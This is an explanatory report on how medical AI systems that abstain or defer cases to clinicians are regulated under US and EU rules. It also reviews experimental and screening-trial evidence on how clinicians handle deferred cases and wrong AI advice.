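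This approach is flexible because the same wording can apply to a camera, a glucose sensor or a new kind of scanner. It also makes products harder for hospitals to compare. One manufacturer may comply by programming its software to reject images from untested machines, and another by printing a restriction in the instructions.

A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, usually has to assess a medical device before it goes on sale if the device poses more than minimal risk. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. If an AI medical device needs this assessment, the EU's AI Act classes it as high-risk, so that law applies too.

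### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets more specific duties on inputs and oversight. It divides them between the *provider* (usually the manufacturer) and the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital).

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to describe the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include specifications for the input data. A provider could specify the required resolution, body part and scanner settings, but the article does not list which specifications to include.

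Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within it or in its surroundings. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans for this. They must also protect the system against attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. Withholding a result when a DICOM tag contradicts the image would be one way to meet the resilience requirement. However, "as resilient as possible" is not a measurable standard, and a stricter check can withhold results from more patients.

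Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article specifically mentions automation bias, a problem that the FDA's radiology rules leave mainly to studies of readers. However, a hospital could still give a radiologist the power to override a result without giving her enough time to examine the film.

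Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the act specifies a minimum record that includes the input data behind each match. It specifies no such minimum for medical devices. A provider could reasonably log every rejected image and the reason, but the article does not explicitly require that.

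Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short to investigate a silent failure discovered a year later, when the hospital may still have the film but no record of whether it passed the quality check.

### The hospital's duty over input data

Article 26 sets duties for the hospital as the system's deployer. To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

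The FDA's special controls apply to manufacturers, but the hospital often chooses the X-ray machine, trains the radiographers and maintains the patient records. It can correct faults that the manufacturer never sees.

The wording is hard to apply to one patient. "Relevant" is fairly clear, since a knee X-ray is irrelevant to a program for lung disease. But "representative" usually describes a collection of data, not a single image. A hospital might comply by checking that its patients and scanners match those described in the instructions. It is less clear whether a single blurred film would breach the duty, because the article does not mention quality, completeness or identity.

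### When the EU duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses that the act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients. Some triage products are also medical devices and could fall under both categories.

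Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Some older software could therefore remain in use for years without meeting the logging and oversight requirements.

The duties may also change before they start. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The articles on logging, oversight and robustness would then not apply to devices directly, but the Commission could introduce similar requirements through the device regulations. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council and does not appear to have become law.

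Manufacturers have a reasonable case for the change, since they would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. But the change could remove the hospital's duty over input data, because the device regulations are directed mainly at manufacturers and sellers. Legislators would need to deliberately preserve that duty.

### Good machine learning practice

Regulators have also agreed on principles that are not legally binding. The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national agencies coordinate their rules, issued its own version in January 2025.

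Several principles concern inputs. Developers should collect data that represent the intended patients, and keep the training and test data independent. They should test the product under clinically relevant conditions, accounting for the measurements that supply its inputs. They should also give users clear information about acceptable inputs and known limitations, and monitor the product after release.

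Another principle is to assess how well the clinician and the AI perform together. A developer that follows it would test what happens after the software rejects an image, as well as how often the rejection is correct. The principles do not prescribe a method for this.

### Binding rules, recommendations and gaps

The table separates legal duties from advice. It leaves out the discussion paper and the bills and proposals, which have no force.

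| Subject | Binding | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor images | US labelling for retinal and radiology software | Tell users which inputs are acceptable | A numerical quality or trust threshold |
| Acquisition device | US hardware specifications or descriptions; EU information on safe combinations | Describe the source of each input | Whether software must block an untested device |
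| Missing or corrupted data | EU duty of resilience from August 2028 | Tell the clinician which values are missing, corrupted or unexpected | How many missing values are too many |
| Records of failures | EU event logs from August 2028 | Monitor performance after release | Which failed checks to record |
| Handoff | EU power to override from August 2028; ordinary reading queue for US triage software | Assess the clinician and AI together | What the clinician receives, and how soon |

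None of these rules sets a numerical trust threshold. A universal threshold would make little sense, because a score of 0.7 from one product does not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The safe threshold also depends on the disease and on what happens to rejected patients. Regulators could instead require each manufacturer to publish its product's threshold, the share of patients the product rejects, and its accuracy with rejected patients included. Hospitals could then compare products that use different thresholds.

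A quality threshold can become part of what a regulator authorises, as it did when the FDA reviewed IDx-DR's new quality classifier. A hospital that adjusts a threshold itself may be using the product outside the conditions under which the manufacturer tested it, even if the change suits its patients better.

The handoff is a larger gap because a standard for it would be easier to write. A rule could require every deferred case to arrive with the original input, the reason for deferral, the time and the name of the person now responsible. None of the US or EU rules described here requires all four. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* argues that handoffs will matter more as regulation loosens and AI systems take on more work. It suggests that developers could train systems to be more cautious and ask for help, but that companies may have little incentive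 to do so unless regulators require it.

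## How do clinicians decide cases that the system hands back?

When a system defers a chest X-ray, the diagnosis depends on the clinician who reads it next. Developers rarely observe that clinician. They usually take decisions that clinicians made without the system and calculate how accurate the combination would have been:

combined accuracy = coverage × AI accuracy on answered cases + (1 − coverage) × clinician accuracy on deferred cases

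This calculation assumes that clinicians who know the system has abstained make the same decisions they would make without the system. The CoDoC results depend on that assumption. Sun and colleagues describe simulated human readings as the current standard in research on deferral.

In a hypothetical example, a system answers 80% of cases with 95% accuracy, and clinicians working alone diagnose the remaining cases with 80% accuracy. If learning that the system abstained lowers the clinicians' accuracy to 70%, wrong diagnoses in the cases handed back rise from 20% to 30%, but combined accuracy falls only from 92% to 90%.

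### Withheld predictions in respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026). They studied 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom worked in hospital medicine. The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The experiment covered three common causes, each with a standard treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, so each case required three separate decisions.

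The researchers wrote up 45 real patients, with their history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses. Each clinician then worked through nine cases online:

1. The first three cases came without any AI.
2. The clinician then learned about a tool that scores each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning that the condition is likely.
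3. Six more cases followed, three of which had at least one prediction that the researchers expected to mislead. By random assignment, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the misleading ones.

Before continuing, the second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

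The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions (three for each patient), and about nine in ten of those 28 were wrong. Both groups could see the other 107, which were right 91% of the time. This method tests how clinicians react to abstention separately from how good the rule that triggers it is. A real system would not have the correct diagnosis, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

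The results for the 28 misleading predictions were:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed in diagnosis | 39% | 44% | 46% |

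Clinicians' treatment decisions were 62% accurate without AI. Accuracy fell significantly, to 50%, when they were shown the system's wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy was 55%, and the difference from 62% was not statistically significant. However, clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments when the system abstained, compared with 31% when they had no AI, and that increase was statistically significant.

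Withholding the predictions prevented needless treatment but did not reduce missed treatment. When a patient has pneumonia, a wrong prediction is a low score. Clinicians who saw "the model defers to you" missed about as many treatments as those who mostly saw a false "unlikely". Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome registered in advance, recovered almost completely, to 62%. Missed diagnoses also rose, but not significantly. Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to differences from that baseline. Only the comparison between the two groups that used the AI was randomized, and the paper reports no significance test for the difference between their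 accuracies of 50% and 55%.

### Why abstention might lead to missed treatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have given more weight to the conditions that the tool did score, because these came to mind more easily. The experiment tested neither explanation. Forgetfulness is less likely, since the form asked clinicians to rate the likelihood of each condition separately.

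Deferral may affect clinicians less if they have used decision support tools before. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one at work, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test the difference. The experienced group was also older and had larger shares of men and physicians. The survey asked about any "clinical decision support tool", which could include a simple drug alert, so some of the experienced group may never have used AI.

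Length of training does not seem to explain the missed treatments. Missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose training is shorter. However, wrong predictions lowered overall treatment accuracy by 10 points among physicians and 18 among the others, and withholding those predictions recovered only 2 points for physicians but 13 for the others.

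Nobody's health depended on the answers in the online survey, and clinicians may rely on AI differently when a real patient could die. Half of the AI-assisted cases contained a misleading prediction, probably far more than a hospital would accept. The appendix also reports that a fault in case selection showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first without AI and later with it. Removing the second encounter did not affect the results.

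### A wildlife task in which deferral helped

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Many of the animals were distant or hidden. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, though the participants did not know it had deferred on every one. Each photograph came with no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the deferral and the prediction.

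Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred, compared with 50% for guessing. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered average accuracy.

The photograph experiment differs from the respiratory failure experiment most importantly in how much the AI withheld. Each photograph raised one question, so a deferral left the participant with no answer from the AI. In the respiratory failure cases, the tool might withhold its pneumonia score but still show scores for the other two conditions. A clinician could then accept one of those conditions as a sufficient explanation and stop looking.

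Looking harder may also help more with photographs than with X-rays, because a second look can reveal a distant gazelle but may not settle whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia or fluid. When the AI deferred, clinicians in the Jabbour experiment rated cases as slightly more difficult than they did without AI (1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale), yet they missed more treatments.

The baselines differ as well. Bondi and colleagues mixed photographs without messages among the others, after participants had practised with the AI. Their result shows that a deferral message can help people who know an AI is involved, but not that those people decide as they would have without an AI, which the simulations assume. Bondi and colleagues doubt that the pattern would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

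### How abstention affects later advice

Abstention can also change how people respond when the system does give an answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of financial decisions. The AI always gave advice to one group, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

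Among people who rated themselves as financially skilled, acceptance of this final advice was 38.2% if the AI had always advised and 53.3% if it had sometimes abstained. Among the rest, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, which was not a significant difference. The skilled group may have found it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own judgement. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which two of three departments found AI advice so burdensome that they stopped using it.

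Clinicians may respond differently. The participants were lay people making choices about credit cards and pensions, and the "experts" were the 30% who rated their own skills highest. The always-advised group also received two recommendations to take an alternative option, even if they had already made a good choice. Irritation with that advice could explain some of the gap.

In the respiratory failure experiment, the AI's abstentions did not seem to make clinicians less willing to use the predictions they could see. When the AI's predictions were mostly right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% for the group that saw every prediction and 83% for the group that saw predictions along with deferrals.

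### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Instead of abstaining, a system can show a doubtful result and rely on the clinician to catch any mistake. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Experiments on automation bias support this warning, although the size of the effect varies widely.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a particularly large effect, found by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

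| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports an experiment with the same kind of comparison, in which clinicians diagnosing autism were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong.

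*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* instead compared people's answers before and after they saw AI feedback on X-rays. Incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer.

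Inaccurate AI advice may mislead even clinicians who are sceptical of AI. Bondi and colleagues describe work by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists judged advice labelled as AI worse than advice labelled as human, although people had written all of it. Inaccurate advice still made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

Training does not solve the problem either. A randomised trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, enrolled 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, a large language model (a program that generates text). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic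 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases would be about 28 points. Physicians did not have to look at the recommendations, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. However, the comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial does not show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no AI advice.

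*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial that found much less harm. Pathologists' accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). But the AI was wrong in just 120 observations, so automation bias had few chances to appear. Twelve observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The 10% figure is more relevant to handoffs because a deferral system hands back the cases in which its AI is most likely to be wrong.

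Supporting material can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. But when they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 92% without one. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

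Visual explanations also offer limited protection. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an earlier randomised experiment by Jabbour's group, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

### What a handoff message should carry

Neither "the model defers to you" nor "No advice available" gives a reason, so the clinician cannot tell whether the film needs retaking.

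Suppose software that looks for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the lungs receives a film that cuts off the bottom of the left lung. A more useful message might read:

> The system did not assess fluid around the left lung because the film does not show the bottom of that lung. Fluid may or may not be present. The system did check for a collapsed lung and for fluid around the right lung. Those results are attached, along with the original film, taken at 14:10 on a portable unit. The patient identity and device checks passed, but the field-of-view check failed. The film needs to be read within one hour and is assigned to Dr Mensah, who has not yet accepted it.

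Some of these items come from research on handoffs between clinicians. Many hospitals use I-PASS, a routine for passing patients from one shift to the next. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and describes what might go wrong, and the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Amy Starmer and colleagues studied the introduction of I-PASS at nine North American hospitals and reported in 2014 that medical errors fell by 23%. They compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed, and the programme included training as well as the routine. The study therefore does not show how much any one item helped, nor does it show whether the benefit carries over when one side of the handoff is software.

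| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that the system abstained | Tested | It raised accuracy on wildlife photographs, but clinicians missed more treatments for respiratory failure |
| The reason for abstaining | Proposed | The experiments on abstention did not compare different reasons |
| Which checks failed | Proposed | It would tell staff what to correct |
| What the system did and did not assess | Proposed | It might counter the tendency to treat a missing result as negative |
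| The original data | Proposed | Participants in both deferral experiments had the case or photograph in front of them |
| Urgency | Borrowed | I-PASS starts with how ill the patient is |
| A named recipient who accepts the case | Borrowed | In I-PASS, the incoming doctor confirms the main points |

Telling clinicians that fluid "may or may not be present" might not be enough. Clinicians in the respiratory failure experiment had confirmed almost exactly that point before their first deferral and still missed more treatments. Repeating the statement beside each missing result might work better than explaining it once, but someone would have to test this. A hospital could also require the clinician to record a decision on each unassessed condition before closing the case.

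Some evidence suggests that information about a particular case can help. In a trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, three of six ChatGPT recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with a rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw the benchmark accuracy and the ratings together, the trial cannot show which of them helped. It also tested warnings shown alongside advice, so it is only indirect evidence about messages that replace advice.

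General warnings may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played the part of clinicians classifying tissue samples, and warnings made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

The original data should come with a record of how staff obtained them. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used ultrasound software to scan the same five patients. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, probably because the view, focus or pressure on the probe differed. A specialist who receives only a saved image may not realise that another scan could settle the question. The review also recommends a defined route to expert review and a record of every time a clinician overrides the AI, but it reports no test of either.

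A clinician who receives dozens of messages a day may stop reading them if they are long. Each message should therefore start with the condition the system did not assess and the urgency, with details such as the device check available on request.

### Should the clinician see the tentative diagnosis?

A system that abstains has often calculated an answer anyway. Showing it gives the clinician more information, but answers on deferred cases are less reliable than the system's usual ones. If a correct prediction raises accuracy by *g* percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by *l*, showing predictions improves average accuracy only when

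share of predictions that are right > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

The experiments give very different thresholds:

| Experiment | Gain from a right prediction | Loss from a wrong one | Share that must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues, wildlife photographs | 5.1 points | 8.7 points | 63% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, treatment decisions | 5 points | 12 points | 71% |
| *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, X-rays | 13.4 points | 4.8 points | 26% |

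These calculations are rough because the cases with right predictions differed from those with wrong ones, and because only the wildlife experiment used cases on which a system had actually deferred. The wildlife AI was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred, below the 63% it would have needed. Bondi and colleagues found that the people and the AI tended to do badly on the same photographs. When the AI was right, people often had the same answer already, so its prediction could help them little. When it was wrong, they were unsure and easier to mislead. Telling people that the AI had deferred did not make its prediction safe to show.

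The argument for hiding the prediction is strong when clinicians and the AI find the same cases difficult, but weaker when their strengths differ, as in the work by Sun and colleagues, where the system chose whether to show its suggestion. Hiding a prediction can also delay urgent care. If the software estimates a 40% chance of a collapsed lung, the clinician needs to look at the film soon. The system could mark the case as urgent without giving the diagnosis, although an experienced radiologist might guess what the mark meant.

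One compromise is to show clinicians the AI's tentative diagnosis only after they have recorded their own. Participants in the X-ray study with the lowest threshold answered before seeing any AI feedback, but the study had no comparison group that saw the feedback first. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. The trial did not cover deferred cases, so it is unclear whether the order matters when the AI's answer is doubtful.

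The approach should depend on why the system abstained. If the film may belong to another patient, the system should not show any diagnosis based on it, even later. Predictions from badly blurred films are also best hidden, since nobody knows how often they are right. If the film passed every check but the software rated two diagnoses about equally likely, the clinician could record a reading before opening the software's answer. The thyroid review recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. With enough of these records and confirmed diagnoses, a hospital could calculate how much tentative diagnoses help and harm its own clinicians' decisions, and stop showing them if they did more harm than good.

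## How well does sharing cases between AI and clinicians work in screening programmes?

The deferral experiments gave each clinician only a few cases. Screening programmes examine hundreds of thousands of people without symptoms and can check later who turned out to have the disease, so they are the best test so far of whether AI and clinicians can share cases in ordinary practice.

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. If they suspect cancer, the programme *recalls* the woman for further tests. An *interval cancer* is found after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. Some interval cancers grow quickly after the screening, but others were already visible on the mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites retrospective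 studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial compared two ways of reading mammograms in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After a radiographer took the images, the image archive randomly assigned the examination to one of the two. As of early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

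In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so Transpara never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

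The first five rows below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and the last three from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
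| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI method met the trial's criterion because the upper limit is below 1.20. But the confidence interval also includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial did not establish that AI led to "Fewer missed cancer cases", as the headline of Lund University's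 *AI support in breast cancer screening* says.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. With the same 82 interval cancers but only the control group's 262 screening cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 76%.

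Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them is *overdiagnosis*. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread from where they started and are especially likely to be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. This is encouraging, but the results of later screening rounds would be better evidence.

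### The examinations without a score

Transpara gave no score for 368 examinations in the AI group (0.7%), 342 of them because the software failed. The other 26 women had returned for repeat images, which the archive randomly reassigned to reading without AI. All 368 examinations got the standard reading by two radiologists, and Hernström and colleagues analysed them as part of the AI group. MASAI's results therefore include the software's failures, unlike the main accuracy figures in the IDx-DR trial.

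The fallback added only 0.6% to the AI group's workload, from a second reading for each of the 368 examinations. It was also easy to arrange, because the same radiologists were already reading the control group's mammograms in the standard way. A programme that had cut its staff to match the lower workload would find it harder to cope if the software stopped working for a week.

Radiologists, not Transpara, decided whether the images were good enough, and could request a technical recall, in which the woman returns for new images because of poor quality or positioning. The AI group had 44 technical recalls and the control group had 52. Most examinations in the AI group had only one reader, so there were fewer chances to notice a badly positioned breast, but these numbers are too small to show whether that mattered.

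The meaning of a score can also change. Transpara's developers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but only 7.2% of those in the trial received one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the shares were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. A programme that kept assigning two readers to examinations with a 10 after a software update would send a different set of women to the second reader, so it would need to check the threshold at each update.

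### A simulation in Germany

German researchers had already tested a different rule, which they call *decision referral*, on stored mammograms (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*). The AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It labels examinations below a lower threshold normal and those above an upper threshold suspicious. Radiologists decide the rest without seeing the AI's output. This resembles Chow's rule, except that the researchers chose the thresholds to reach a target sensitivity and specificity instead of assigning a penalty to each mistake.

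They tried 16 pairs of thresholds. These are some of the results from two screening sites that had supplied no training data:

| | Share labelled normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Decision referral, more normal labels and fewer alerts | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
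| Decision referral, fewer normal labels and more alerts | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist when it had to assess every case, but the two together did better than either alone. The AI did well on the cases with extreme scores, and the radiologists handled the rest.

Three features of the study make these results look better or more general than they may be:

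- The test included only cancers that the screening programme had found. If both of the original readers missed a cancer, it did not count as a miss for anyone.
- The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the AI, right or wrong.
- The evaluation left out the 12.3% of examinations that came from less common makes of mammography machine, so it provides no evidence about how the rule performs on them.

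### What radiologists did with the software

Vara, which funded the simulation, also supplied the software for PRAIM, a study of decision referral in Germany's national screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

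The software tagged about 57% of examinations as normal, and the radiologists saw this tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a *safety net* alert appeared if a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The remaining examinations had no tag or alert. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either could send it to a consensus meeting.

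Radiologists did not behave as the simulation had assumed. In the AI group, they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw (48%). They also sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to a consensus meeting, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Under the simulation's assumptions, those 20 women would have been cleared. It is not yet clear how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because that depends on which women later develop cancer.

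The radiologists could also choose whether to use the AI for each examination. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in that viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially had no synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images together, and because annotations made in one viewer did not display properly in another at consensus meetings. As a result, they read the harder cases without the AI's safety net, which could have helped.

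This made a simple comparison between the groups unfair, so Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI, given the readers and the AI's tag. The adjustment made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
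| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Adjustment also changed the group's recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower, possibly because the radiologists who used the AI most tended to recall more women anyway. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including an analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which found almost no effect (0.8%). Still, the claim that the AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment.

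Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with no tag or alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the programme would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. This is another simulation, and it cannot count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, which is too short to count all interval cancers. The paper does not report how many examinations the software could not process.

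Other programmes use the AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Examinations above a set AI score went to consensus even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Because every mammogram had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

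### Scotland's automated grader

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM let the software's result stand without a radiologist, but Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme comes close to relying on software alone for about 40% of its patients. The programme introduced an automated grader for all its retinal photographs in 2012, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*. The software identifies the patients at lowest risk, who need no further analysis and return for screening in one or two years, while people grade everyone else's photographs.

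The software, iGradingM, checks whether the photographs are good enough to grade and looks for early signs of retinopathy. It has only two outputs: "gradable with no retinopathy" and "manual grading required". Blurred photographs and those with signs of disease therefore both go to a human grader. The grader may not know why a case was sent, but has the photograph and must grade it in full. This leaves less room to mistake a missing result for a negative one than in the respiratory failure experiment, where clinicians saw scores for some conditions but not others.

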